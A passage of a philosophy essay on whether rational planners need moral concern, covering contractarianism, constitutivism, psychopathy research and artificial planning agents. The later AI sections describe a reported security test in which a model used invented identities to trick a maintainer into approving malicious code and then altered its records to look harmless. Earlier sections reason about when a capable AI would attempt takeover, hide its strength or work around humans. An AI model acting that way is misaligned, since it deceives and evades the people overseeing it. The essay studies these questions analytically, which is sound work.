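Jan Narveson, another contractarian, gives two reasons for accepting morality: other people can harm us, and we can gain by cooperating with them. Neither applies to an agent that nobody can harm and that can take whatever others produce. In Gauthier's calculation, an agreement worth 2/3 looks attractive because people who can't agree end up with 1/3 each. If one side can get 1 whether or not the other cooperates, that agreement would be a loss for that side.

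Smaller differences in power matter too. Suppose a strong agent can get 0.9 without any agreement and the weaker side can get nothing, but together they can produce 4/3 and divide it as they like. Both would gain from a deal that gave the strong agent 0.95 and the weaker side about 0.38. So inequality worsens the terms for the weak well before it removes the strong agent's reason to make a deal. Hobbes could largely set this problem aside because he thought that even the weakest person could kill the strongest, by secret plot or with others' help, but that is a fact about human bodies and need not hold for every possible planner.

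In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), computer scientist Joyce Chai and philosopher Peter Railton apply contractarian reasoning to artificial agents. They argue that AI agents, whatever their goals, will generally need freedom, security and resources to pursue them, and so would benefit from rules against coercion and deception for essentially the same reasons that people do. They point out that we already apply such rules to corporations, which can follow or break them without having moral emotions. They also cite research in which AI agents learned to cooperate, under some conditions, without anyone programming the norms in.

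Chai and Railton argue that a dominant superintelligence would threaten other AI agents in the same way it would threaten human beings, so those agents would share our interest in preventing it. They claim only that mutual restraint benefits "nearly everyone" and that agents would want reliable schemes of restraint "if feasible".

This argument gives reasons to the potential victims of a dominant agent but none to the dominant agent itself, which is the case that "nearly everyone" leaves out. Before any agent is dominant, however, each has to consider what would happen if it tried to take over and failed. If cooperation is worth 2/3, success 1 and failure 0, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than 2/3. A watchful coalition could keep the chance well below that, and then even an agent that cared only about its own goals would have reason to accept restraint.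 But if one agent becomes much more capable before the others notice, or hides its strength, the coalition will act too late. Chai and Railton have therefore found a good reason to prevent great inequalities of power, but they have not answered the objection for cases where such inequalities already exist.

The argument also does not ensure that the coalition would include human beings. AI agents could restrain one another and treat us as the swindler treats the pensioners. Chai and Railton themselves warn that highly capable AI agents might come to see human practices as obstacles and work around us. They suggest giving such agents a growing part in decisions that affect them, so that they have a stake in shared institutions. This could help while the agents still need something from those institutions.

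### Caring about the agreement

Contractarian arguments show that many self-interested planners have reason to be honest, and people who reason better may well become more honest because of them. In that limited way the arguments support the prediction claim, at least among rough equals who can detect each other's dishonesty. But this reason to be honest comes from the benefits of cooperation. Nicholas Southwood objects that someone who accepts a rule only for those benefits and then breaks it has no reason to feel guilty, and should at most be annoyed with herself for acting irrationally.

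Gauthier could answer that the constrained maximiser does not think about benefits when she keeps her word. Her disposition works only if it holds even when cheating would benefit her, and he thought that people who live by such rules come to value them for their own sake. Hampton doubted that purely self-interested people could come to do this without some natural inclination to morality. But suppose the swindler does come to value keeping her word for its own sake. Her partner falls ill after doing his share of the work, and she pays him in full although he can never help or harm her again. She now has an ideal of fidelity that goes beyond her own advantage. She still has no such tie to the forty pensioners, who never had anything to bargain with, and she can pay her partner out of their savings.

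## Whether the standards of agency bind someone who does not care about them

Suppose one of the arguments from agency to morality showed that nobody could be an agent without a commitment to sparing the pensioners. The swindler could still ask why she should be an agent. She might say that she doesn't care whether she is one, as long as she gets the money. If she has no reason to be an agent, it is unclear why the standards of agency should give her a reason to drop the fraud.

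### Chess, houses and the reason to take part

A constitutive standard is one that belongs to the nature of a thing or activity. Korsgaard's example is that a house must give shelter. Similarly, someone who moves her rooks diagonally is not playing chess. We can also use constitutive standards to judge how good something is of its kind. A chess move is better, as a chess move, the closer it brings the player to checkmate.

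Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, imagines playing chess in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing the rook may be the correct move, but the player should get out. Similarly, the fact that houses need roofs gives a builder a reason to put up a roof only if she has a reason to build a house, perhaps because her family needs somewhere to live. In both cases, the standards give someone a reason to act only if she has a reason from outside the activity to take part in it.

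### Enoch's shmagent

In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch argued that agency is like chess in this respect. He imagined a shmagent, who is much like an agent but lacks whatever aim is constitutive of agency. Korsgaard thinks that to act is to constitute oneself as a unified agent. The shmagent replies, "Perhaps I can't act without aiming at self-constitution, but why should I act?" He is content to perform "shmactions", which are much like actions but lack that aim.

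Enoch is willing to suppose that constitutivists are right about what agency involves, and even that norms follow from it, but he denies that these norms have authority by themselves. On his view, constitutivists can establish only that *if* someone has a reason to be an agent, she has a reason to do what agency requires. They still need to show that she has a reason to be an agent. If that reason comes from something other than the nature of agency, then agency is not the ultimate source of reasons that constitutivists hoped it was.

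Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, points out that a shmagent can accept that moral norms bind everyone and deny only that their authority comes from agency. So Enoch's objection is not an argument against morality, and the swindler cannot use it to show that she has no reason to spare the pensioners. On Foot's later view, their ruin is itself the reason to spare them, and that reason does not depend on the authority of agency.

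Constitutivists might try to avoid the problem by starting from a larger activity that includes both agency and shmagency. Ferrero calls this "uberagency" and notes that someone could then ask why she should be an uberagent, and so on without end. If the question is always legitimate, no constitutive standard can give anyone an unconditional reason.

### Whether anyone can step outside agency

Ferrero thinks the questions stop at agency, which he calls inescapable because it differs from chess in two ways. Agency covers every other activity, since anyone who plays chess, builds a house or gives up either is acting. It also covers reflection on itself. Someone can stop playing chess while she decides whether to go on playing, but she has to exercise her agency to decide whether to go on being an agent, because she is weighing reasons for and against doing something.

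Ferrero does not deny that people stop being agents when they fall asleep or die, or that some decide to end their lives. But a person making that decision is looking for a good enough reason, and if she goes ahead she has to take the necessary means, so she is not indifferent to the standards of agency. A being that really was indifferent to them could not challenge anybody. It might happen to make the same sounds as Enoch's shmagent, but Ferrero thinks this would matter no more than a parrot reciting the speech.

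Enoch suggested that a shmagent who cannot leave the game might play it half-heartedly, without accepting its aims as his own. People can play chess this way. A woman forced to play at gunpoint may make only legal moves but be ready to cheat as soon as it is safe. Ferrero replies that she is only pretending to play chess, and that she pretends intentionally and for a reason. Someone who tried to pretend to be an agent would therefore really be exercising agency.

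This limited claim is convincing, because the swindler cannot suspend her practical reasoning while she decides whether to engage in it. Ferrero says there is no guarantee that an agent who asks whether she has reason to be an agent will find that she does, and he leaves aside whether any substantive norms follow from agency.

### Being unable to leave

Enoch replied in 2011 that being unable to leave a game does not give anyone a reason to play it well. Paakkunainen illustrates the point with a made-up game of stealing food from children, which has its own standards of good play. Being unable to stop playing would not give a man a reason to steal the food. Enoch thinks that inferring "You should do it" from "You can't help doing it" is no better than inferring it from "You do it".

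Enoch also denies that it matters whether a shmagent could raise the question without undermining himself. Suppose a philosopher argues in a philosophy paper that nobody should write philosophy papers, because writing them corrupts the mind. She is being inconsistent, but if her argument is sound, everyone else who writes them still has a problem. He thinks constitutivists likewise have to answer the question about agency, whoever asks it.

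Constitutivists can reply that they never meant to infer norms directly from inescapability, and Leffler (2019) defends Ferrero this way in *New Shmagency Worries*. On this view, inescapability shows only that an agent cannot reject agency from outside it, and constitutivists can explain separately why agency's standards have authority. The defence is fair, but the swindler was asking for that separate explanation. Without it, she is in much the same position as the man who can't stop playing the food game.

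### Whether a non-agent could have reasons

Silverstein offers such an explanation, and he thinks constitutivists should stop talking about inescapability. He can leave his office only by doing something in it, such as standing up, but that doesn't make the office inescapable ("My office is not Alcatraz"). Similarly, people can leave agency by taking a sleeping pill, even though taking the pill is an action.

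Silverstein distinguishes two ways of understanding the question "Why be an agent?" On one, an agent is asking whether to remain an agent. People face this question when they consider having a nap, a general anaesthetic or a third martini, or when, as soldiers, they consider throwing themselves on a grenade. Silverstein thinks we can answer it by applying the standards of agency, and that sometimes the answer is to stop being an agent. Suppose every action aimed at pleasure, and pleasure was therefore the standard for actions. People who pursue pleasure too deliberately often get less of it, so by this standard they might have reason to deliberate less. That would not undermine the standard, because the reason would get its authority from that same standard.

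The question may instead come from someone who isn't an agent, in which case Silverstein thinks it makes no sense. A sleeping person, for example, does not wake up for a reason, because they cannot yet act for one. Enoch might say that shmagents have reasons for shmactions, but Silverstein replies that inventing a word does not show that there is a new kind of reason. If Silverstein announced that rocks perform "ractions", nobody would wonder what reasons rocks have to perform them. On Silverstein's view, a reason for action just *is* a consideration that relates in the right way to the aim constitutive of action, so there is no further question of whether agents have a reason to heed that aim.

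If this account of reasons is correct, it answers Enoch. But it is a substantial theory that needs its own defence. People who think the pensioners' ruin counts against the fraud, whatever the aim of action is, will reject it.

Silverstein's account is also awkward for anyone who wants to derive morality from agency. On this account, if agency required a commitment to morality and the swindler had none, she would have no reasons at all, like a squirrel, and so would not be ignoring a good reason to stop. To say that she reasons badly, constitutivists have to say that she has the commitment and fails to live up to it. Korsgaard says this, so she has to show that the swindler has it.

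### Whether constitutivists need a reason to be an agent

Paakkunainen thinks that constitutivists and their critics have spent too long on whether a shmagent's question is intelligible. A shmagent might be a purely theoretical thinker who never acts but understands what agents and reasons are. It seems possible for such a thinker to read Enoch, find him persuasive and ask whether agents have any reason to be agents. Paakkunainen argues that constitutivists can answer "no" without weakening their position.

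A tomato is red because of how its surface reflects light, and perhaps how typical viewers respond to it. Those properties don't have to be red themselves, and the tomato doesn't have to get its colour from some other red thing. Similarly, facts about agency might explain why the pensioners' ruin is a reason without there being any prior reason to be an agent.

Such a prior reason would not help constitutivists anyway. If it came from outside agency, their theory would no longer account for all reasons. If it came from agency, they would have to explain how, as they already must for every other reason.

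This seems right, and it answers the demand that everyone first have a reason to be an agent, but the comparison with chess still stands. The nature of chess makes some moves good *as chess moves* without giving anyone a reason to make them, so constitutivists have to explain why agency is different. Paakkunainen accepts this but thinks they would have to explain it even without Enoch's objection. Until they do, telling the swindler that she would be a better agent if she spared the pensioners is like telling her that she would be a better chess player if she castled earlier.

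### Several kinds of agency

Evan Tiffany, whose argument Leffler discusses, thinks constitutivists equivocate between two kinds of agency. When they argue that nobody can opt out of agency, they mean something minimal, such as being able to act for reasons. But they derive norms from something much richer, such as a commitment to the categorical imperative. People might be unable to opt out of the first kind but able to do without the second.

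Leffler thinks this begs the question, because constitutivists such as Korsgaard hold that there is only one relevant kind of agency and that it is rich from the start. He instead describes creatures that fall outside her account but still seem to have reasons. Beliefs and desires explain everything his Martians do, as Hume's followers say, and universal laws play no part in their psychology. His Saturnians run on "besires", single mental states that both represent a fact and motivate the creature to act on it. Both kinds of creature are intelligent and well informed. They consider the facts, treat some as counting for or against an option, weigh them and reach a conclusion.

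If Korsgaard is right about agency, these creatures are not agents. Yet they seem to have reasons, or at least something that plays the same role. They can also wonder whether it would be better to become agents of Korsgaard's kind. Silverstein said this question makes no sense, but it seems to make sense when these creatures ask it.

A constitutivist might reply that human beings are not Martians and cannot become them. Leffler answers that we should want one explanation of everybody's reasons, and that a theory that explains only some of them is probably false even about those. This does not settle the matter, since different kinds of creature might have reasons from different sources, as Foot's view allows. But Korsgaard could accept the constitutivist's reply only by narrowing her argument, which she meant to hold for anyone who can ask whether an impulse is a reason.

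She could instead deny that Martians are possible. Perhaps a creature that weighs facts as reasons must already be following universal principles, whatever its psychology. Leffler is right that this would take a lot of argument. But describing the Martians doesn't prove that they are possible either, since one can also describe something impossible, such as a mathematician finding the largest prime number.

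Other philosophers defend agency as something worth having. Michael Bratman, for example, thinks the norms of planning are justified partly because following them helps people govern themselves. Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, objects that this defence works only if the value it appeals to favours agency over every close alternative. Suppose the categorical imperative matters because following it makes people happy, and it forbids lying. If a murderer comes to the door every Tuesday asking for a friend who is hiding inside, it would be better to follow the imperative every day except Tuesday. Someone who did so would count as a shmagent by Korsgaard's standard, but would produce more happiness than an agent.

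Leffler uses similar cases against the claim that agency requires coherence. He imagines creatures who obey the instrumental principle except at two o'clock on Tuesday mornings. These creatures would show that an agent need not be coherent all the time, but not that a planner could do without coherence, since they rely on it for the rest of the week. Leffler also describes fickle Mercurians, who often take the means to their ends only because their desires happen to draw their attention to those means. They may get by from day to day, but it is hard to believe they could carry out a two-year fraud.

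### What the swindler cannot escape

Tiffany's objection is stronger than Leffler allows, because it need not assume that there are two kinds of agent. Tiffany can just ask constitutivists to show that the agency nobody can step out of is the same agency that has moral requirements built into it. Ferrero's own paper gives this demand some support. He distinguishes the general concept of agency from particular conceptions of it, such as Korsgaard's, and says that his defence concerns only the concept. He adds that a shmagent who doesn't care about self-constitution may just be proposing a different conception of agency. Such a shmagent would be a problem for Korsgaard's view, though not for constitutivism in general.

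The swindler plausibly can't escape thin agency while she is asking what to do. She has to look for considerations on either side, give them some weight and, for the most part, take the steps her decision requires. But she already does all this well, and is no closer to giving up the fraud.

Someone who does not care about the standards of agency would be in real difficulty if she could not escape a thick kind of agency, which included giving other people's reasons the same force as her own. Ferrero's argument does not show that she cannot escape it. She can ask why she should be an agent of that kind, and she seems to need only thin agency to ask. She does not undermine herself by asking this, as she would by asking for a reason to care about reasons.

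To establish that the swindler is mistaken, constitutivists would have to show that nobody can have the thin kind of agency without the thick kind, so that asking for a reason and acting on the answer already involves a commitment to other people. Korsgaard's argument about public reasons and Walden's argument about interpretation both attempt something like this, but neither shows that other people's reasons bind the swindler. Constitutivists would also have to explain why the commitment gives her a reason and is not merely a fact about how her mind works.

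The Kantians' opponents would win if they showed that a creature can deliberate fully without any such commitment. Stipulating that Martians do so is not enough, and pointing to actual swindlers may not be either, because a Kantian can always say that the commitment is there but unnoticed. To rule that out, opponents would have to go through how the swindler asks for a reason, weighs it and acts on it, and show that no step requires her to give the pensioners' reasons any force.

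## Whether psychopaths are rational agents without moral concern

Many philosophers have turned from imaginary swindlers to psychopaths, who seem to be real people of the same sort. In the popular picture, a psychopath is clever and cool-headed, and knows the moral rules but doesn't care about them. If there are such people and they reason well, it is harder to believe the reasons claim, that ignoring moral reasons is a failure of practical reason. If psychopaths also reason badly about their own affairs, the claim gains some support, because both failings might come from the same defect.

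In *Michael Smith, Rationalism, and the Moral Psychology of Psychopathy*, Zarpentine distinguishes two claims that rationalists may make. The conceptual claim is that calling an act morally required means that reason requires it. The second claim is that reason really does require people to act morally. Rational amoralists would threaten the second claim. Someone who gave it up but kept the conceptual claim would have to conclude that there are no substantial moral truths, so Zarpentine thinks we would then have some reason to give up both. But Zarpentine accepts that one first has to show that psychopaths really are rational amoralists.

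### Who counts as a psychopath

The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley popularised the idea of psychopathy in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). According to The Marshall Project (2025), most researchers remained unconvinced or could not agree on a definition. Robert Hare's 1991 checklist gave them a standard measure. An assessor interviews the person, reviews their records, and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2. In North America, the usual threshold for psychopathy is 30 out of 40.

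Eight of the items concern how a person treats others and what they feel, such as lying, manipulation, callousness and lack of remorse. Most of the others concern how the person lives, such as impulsivity, irresponsibility and a lack of realistic long-term goals. The swindler could score the maximum of 16 points on the first eight. But she makes long-term plans and resists temptation, so even with a few points for her crimes she would fall well short of 30. The standard diagnosis therefore tends to exclude the kind of person the philosophical argument is about.

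Many studies instead use questionnaires that students or members of the public fill in about themselves. A high scorer may just be more callous than most undergraduates. Total scores can also hide differences between traits. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that the four groups of traits on Hare's checklist had contrasting associations with people's decisions in moral dilemmas.

In *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Larsen (2025) criticises the science behind the diagnosis and argues that the legal system has misused it. If psychopathy is not a single condition, philosophers cannot cite its effects on reasoning as if it were. But some people may still lack remorse, whatever psychiatrists call them, and the philosophical question is about those people.

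### Moral and conventional rules

Philosophers most often cite an experiment that uses a task the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed for children. By the age of four, most children can tell that hitting someone would be wrong even if no rule forbade it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be all right if the school allowed it.

In 1995 James Blair gave a version of the moral/conventional task to ten psychopathic and ten other offenders, all in custody on charges of murder or manslaughter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* reports that the other offenders answered much as ordinary adults do, while the psychopaths treated moral and conventional rules alike. Levy (2014) notes in *Psychopaths and blame* that the psychopaths tended to say that none of the acts, whether hitting people or talking in class, would be acceptable, whoever allowed them.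 They may have answered this way because prisoners who hope for release have an obvious motive to condemn everything.

Shaun Nichols used Blair's result against moral rationalism in *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism* (2002). He argued that if moral judgement comes from reason, people with poor moral judgement should have some defect in their reasoning. But Blair's psychopaths were of normal intelligence. Difficulty seeing other people's points of view also seemed an unlikely explanation, because autistic children often have this difficulty and Blair had found that they can tell moral rules from conventional ones. Nichols concluded that psychopaths lack a normal emotional response to suffering, and that the capacity for moral judgement depends on this response.

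Nichols also challenged the conceptual claim. He told students about a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care, and most of them thought the man really understood that it was wrong. This suggests that ordinary speakers see no contradiction in the idea of an amoralist. The finding is less of a problem for Michael Smith's version of internalism, on which amoralists can exist but are irrational.

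Nichols's main argument depends on Blair's result, and a larger study gives reason to doubt it. *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, 2012) tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy. The prisoners had to choose which acts were moral wrongs and which were merely conventional ones, so nobody could make a good impression by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict the prisoners' accuracy, but IQ and some narrower groups of psychopathic traits did.

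In the forced-choice task, someone can sort acts correctly just by knowing what other people consider morally wrong, as an anthropologist might in a foreign country. So the study does not show that the prisoners themselves thought hitting people was wrong. Blair's task is also open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker in which ordinary children stopped distinguishing the two kinds of rule once the examples were equally serious. Levy and others had inferred from Blair's findings that psychopaths are less responsible for their crimes, or not responsible at all, which was a lot to conclude from work that began with ten prisoners.

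### How different their moral judgements are

Other researchers have asked people to respond to moral dilemmas or to rank reasons for a decision. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 such studies, with 4,376 participants. None of the studies used Turiel's task. The correlation between psychopathy and atypical moral judgement was 0.14 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), so psychopathy accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

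| What the studies measured | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Willingness to sacrifice one person to save several | 0.16 |
| Less advanced moral reasoning | 0.10 (not statistically significant) |
| Both measures, published studies | 0.18 |
| Both measures, unpublished studies | 0.03 (not statistically significant) |

Even these figures may be too high, because the unpublished studies found almost no effect. The difference between published and unpublished studies was not quite statistically significant, however. Results also varied widely between studies. Only seven of the samples, totaling fewer than 400 people, came from forensic settings, though Marshall and colleagues found no sign that the type of sample affected the results.

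It is also odd to count some of these answers as moral deficits. The dilemma studies treated willingness to push a man off a bridge to save five others as atypical, but many utilitarians think pushing him is right. Psychopaths might choose to push him because they care about saving lives or because they do not mind killing the man.

A newer method helps tell these explanations apart. Researchers vary whether the act in each dilemma does more good than harm and whether moral norms forbid or require it. In studies that *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews, people with more psychopathic traits were consistently less sensitive to moral norms. Some, but not all, of the studies also found them less sensitive to consequences. So their answers do not seem to come from an unusual concern to save as many people as possible.

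There is some evidence that psychopathic traits affect what people would do more than what they think is right. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found this pattern among French students. Maaike Cima and colleagues had earlier found that psychopathic offenders judged dilemmas much as other people do, and suggested that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

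The evidence on whether psychopaths care about others is mixed. Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, combined 14 studies of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, with 5,328 participants. Psychopathy had the strongest negative link with affective empathy, the tendency to share other people's feelings, while the correlation for Machiavellianism was −0.29. But people who describe themselves as callous on one questionnaire would be expected to report little empathy on another. A 2020 review by Larsen and others of behavioural studies of diagnosed psychopaths, cited by Sackris in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, found no consistent, well-replicated deficits in conscience, remorse, empathy or moral judgement. Sackris has written papers with Larsen and shares his scepticism. Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the relationship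 between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types*, also describe the findings on reduced emotional reactions as inconsistent.

If psychopaths can make normal moral judgements, Nichols's main argument loses a premise, but rationalists are not much better off. Someone who judges that robbing pensioners is wrong and robs them anyway, without a qualm, is a better example of an amoralist than someone who never understood the judgement. Rationalists then have to find the fault in his practical reasoning.

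### Prudence and learning from punishment

Heidi Maibom and Jeanette Kennett think psychopaths' practical reason is impaired. In *Moral unreason*, Maibom (2005) argues that this impairment allows rationalists to explain psychopaths' moral failings as well as philosophers who emphasise emotion can. In *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, Kennett (2006) concludes that rationalism is compatible with the evidence. Cleckley's descriptions support their view. His patients often ruined their own prospects for very little gain, and he listed poor judgement, failure to learn from experience and the lack of any life plan among the signs of psychopathy.

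Laboratory studies have found something similar. In 1987 Joseph Newman and his colleagues had prisoners play a card game for small sums of money. They arranged the deck so that early cards usually won and later ones usually lost, and players could stop whenever they liked. The psychopaths played longer and lost more than the other prisoners. In other experiments, participants learned by trial and error which numbers to respond to, winning money for correct responses and losing it for mistakes. Psychopaths kept responding to too many of the losing numbers.

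But the psychopaths did about as well as everyone else when Newman's players had to wait five seconds after each card and could see a record of their results. They also did about as well as others on the number task when they could only lose money and had no reward to pursue. So they seem able to learn from punishment, but to overlook it when they are intent on a reward. This is a weakness in practical reasoning, since a prudent person notices that she is losing without anyone making her stop and look. But it is narrower than a general inability to pursue one's own good, and the swindler, who turned down several chances of quick money, does not have it.

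The checklist also complicates Maibom's and Kennett's case. It gives people points for being impulsive and for having no realistic long-term goals, so people with high scores are imprudent partly by definition. To show that a lack of moral concern goes with imprudence, researchers would have to measure the two separately.

Zavaliy (2012), in *On Rational Amoralists*, thinks it is a mistake to call psychopaths irrational. He holds that the charge is false if it means that they are bad at pursuing their own ends, and conceptually problematic if it means something else. The card game makes the first claim less certain. The second raises a fair question for rationalists, who have to say what "irrational" means when they apply it to a psychopath who does look after himself.

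Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, accepts that psychopaths' defect may be emotional but denies that this counts against rationalism. He draws on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients with damage to the front of the brain, who kept their intelligence but lost many normal emotional reactions and made ruinous decisions about work and money. If people need emotions to respond to reasons, a defect in someone's emotions can also be a defect in his reasoning. This is a good reply to Nichols, but Damasio's patients mainly show that people need emotions to look after themselves. To extend the point to how psychopaths treat their victims, Coates needs the further premise that other people's suffering gives psychopaths a reason, which a follower of Hume will not grant.

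### The group that would matter most

Even if everyone who lacks moral concern were also imprudent, and both failings came from the same brain abnormality, this would not show that moral concern is part of practical rationality. A stroke in the left side of the brain often affects both speech and the right arm, because the areas that control them are close together, but being able to move the arm is not part of being able to speak. Nor have researchers found a clear abnormality of this kind. Sackris cites one review of brain-imaging studies that found no meaningful differences between psychopaths and other people, and another in which most studies found no link between psychopathy and the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion.

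We would learn more from a group of people with intact prudence and no moral concern. To look for one, researchers would have to select people only for their indifference to others, and recruit them outside prisons, since prisons probably hold few careful wrongdoers. They would also need to check that the participants understood moral claims and were not just boasting about being tough. Then they could test whether the participants saved money, kept to their plans and noticed when a plan had stopped working. Studies based on total checklist scores are poorly suited to finding such a group, because people with no moral concern score higher if they are also reckless.

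If researchers found a prudent psychopath, it would refute the claim that moral indifference in human beings always comes with poor reasoning about one's own life. Foot could still say that justice and prudence are separate parts of practical rationality, so a person can have one without the other. Korsgaard could still say that the psychopath had a commitment to morality that he had not noticed. But if a prudent psychopath would not count against their views, an imprudent one does little to support them. Rationalists who cite psychopaths' poor performance on card tasks as evidence for the reasons claim should lose some confidence in it if researchers find prudent psychopaths.

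## Whether the accounts hold for artificial planning systems

Researchers have not found a group of people who plan well and have no moral concern. Engineers can try to build such a planner, and they have had a philosophical theory of planning to work from since the 1980s.

The American philosopher Michael Bratman set out the theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. People have too little time to work out the best thing to do at every moment, and they need to fit what they do today with what they and others will do next month. So they settle on rough plans early and fill in the details later. A woman who decides in March to spend August in Lisbon can stop comparing it with Rome and start looking at flights. Plans can do this job only if they meet three requirements:

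- Her intentions have to be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, so she cannot also plan to spend August in Oslo.
- She has to fill in the necessary means in time, which is the instrumental principle applied to plans.
- Her plan has to be reasonably stable. She should not reopen it whenever she sees a nice photograph of Rome, but she should if her airline goes bankrupt.

In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the theory into a design for computer programs. Such designs became known as belief-desire-intention architectures, because the program stores its beliefs, desires and intentions separately. One component looks for ways to achieve what the program already intends, and another looks for opportunities when the world changes. A filter removes options that conflict with existing intentions, so the program uses its limited computing time to compare the rest.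 If a conflicting option seems important enough, an override lets it through and the program reconsiders its plan.

How easily the override should operate depends on how fast the surroundings change. In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested programs that scored points by reaching holes that appeared and disappeared in a simulated world. Programs that often reconsidered their plans did better than those that seldom did when the world changed fast, but worse when it changed slowly.

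### A program that buys towels

Suppose a hotel chain gives a purchasing program a linen budget of £20,000 and the goal of getting 4,000 towels by 1 May as cheaply as possible. The program finds a mill that charges £4.50 a towel and sets aside £18,000, which rules out spending £5,000 of the budget on bathrobes. It books a lorry and fills in the customs form. When another mill cuts its price by a penny, the program ignores the offer, but when a flood closes the port, it looks for another route.

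The program also has an inspector's report that the mill takes away its workers' passports and locks them in at night. A second mill has no such record and charges £4.90, which would bring the order to £19,600, within the budget. But the report affects the program's choice only if a police raid might delay the towels. The program buys from the first mill, and in doing so meets all three of Bratman's requirements.

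If the chain added a rule against forced labour, the program would buy from the second mill and meet the three requirements exactly as well as before. The requirements constrain how its plans fit together, and it can meet them whether or not those plans take any account of the workers. So planning agency as such requires no moral orientation.

Planning with others does not change this. Bratman later explained how people act together by how their individual plans interlock. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) notes that this account needs no group mind. A second program might schedule the chain's lorries, and each program could adjust its plans to suit the other's. Neither would have to give any weight to the people in the mill, who have no part in the plan.

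Korsgaard could accept all this but deny that the program acts in her sense, and Foot could say that her theory was never about programs. How much the example damages their accounts therefore depends on whether such systems are agents and, if so, what kind.

### Whether today's AI agents are agents

Many current AI agents are "language agents", a term Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini use in *AI Wellbeing* (2025). Developers build them by surrounding a large language model, which by itself only turns one text into another, with software that lets it remember, plan and act. In a well-known example from 2023, 25 characters live in a simulated town called Smallville. At each step, the software sends the model a character's biography, goals and relevant memories, prompts it for the character's next action, and carries out that action. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's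 Day party, invited the others and collected their suggestions.

Chai and Railton prefer not to ask simply whether a system is an agent. They ask how far it has each of seven capacities:

1. representing its surroundings, its own state and what it could do
2. having goals
3. estimating how well each possible action would serve them
4. choosing on that basis
5. planning and monitoring its own progress
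6. learning when things do not turn out as expected
7. doing all this without outside control

A robotic vacuum cleaner has several of these capacities to a modest degree. An AI agent asked to buy someone a film ticket has them to a greater degree, since it may check the showings, read reviews, consider what the person usually likes and then pay, without prompting at each step. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* gives a shorter list that includes acting for reasons, which is missing from the seven. That omission matters because most of the views about the swindler concern reasons. A system might score highly on all seven capacities while responding only to prices and deadlines.

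Patrick Butlin's test is stricter. According to Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, it requires that an agent be able to use information about its goals to change itself, so that it gets better at reaching them over several steps. A towel program that got every recipe from its programmers would fail, because its success would be due entirely to their knowledge. One that learned from late deliveries which mills to avoid could pass. Butlin thinks the Smallville characters pass.

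Others deny that present systems are agents. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that they cannot act intentionally because they have no mental states, whether these are understood as inner representations or as whatever best makes sense of a thing's behaviour. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, require an agent to have norms that come from its own conditions of existence. A bacterium has such norms because it will die if it doesn't find food, but they conclude that language models have none. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also contrast AI systems with bacteria, and describe language models as reactive and unable to adapt to new situations.

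That last description now looks out of date. Fourie reports a cyber-security test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 looked up the maintainers of a piece of software, invented several identities and tried to trick one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. This does not refute Semler, since a system without mental states might behave this way, but the model's behaviour is hard to describe as merely reacting. It also resembles what the swindler does, since the model used deception to pursue a goal someone else had given it.

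The origin of a goal seems to matter less than people often suppose. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) summarises a 2026 symposium at which Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that philosophers think of agents as pursuing their own ends, whereas people assign AI systems theirs. Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to stricter standards than human beings, whose biology and upbringing shape what they want. The swindler may have got her love of comfort from her mother, and an accountant gets most of her tasks from her employer. But both, unlike the towel program, can ask whether the end is worth pursuing.

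Sebo distinguished three levels of agency. Minimal agents pursue goals and adapt to their surroundings, intentional agents also have beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agents can revise their beliefs and desires in response to reasons. Bratman's requirements apply to anything that forms intentions, while Korsgaard's argument applies only to rational agents.

### Machines that can step back

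Korsgaard's argument begins with someone who cannot act on a desire until she has endorsed it. The towel program never has to decide whether a low price is a reason to buy, because its programmers have already decided that it is. The argument therefore does not apply to the program, and the program's failure to take the workers into account is not a counterexample. But if Korsgaard excludes such programs, she has to accept that something can carry out a long and complicated plan without any commitment to morality.

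Language agents are harder to classify, because they can write a page about whether to follow an instruction and then act differently as a result. Formosa and colleagues deny that such an agent is examining its own values. They compare present systems to people who grow up under severe oppression and absorb values they never learn to question. The Smallville design fits this description, because its characters draw conclusions from their memories but cannot revise their goals. A designer could remove that limit by letting the system rewrite its list of goals, but someone would still have to show that it did so for reasons.

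A language model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely options, so it might recommend the first mill on one run and the second on the next, given the same facts. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that this variation is not choice, and that the model does not own its outputs as commitments. Korsgaard would object similarly, since a system that treats forced labour as a reason on only one run is like the man in the café who denies that wanting cake was a reason at any other time. But randomness cannot be the whole problem, because engineers can turn it off, or have the system store a decision and stick to it, and the result still might not be a commitment.

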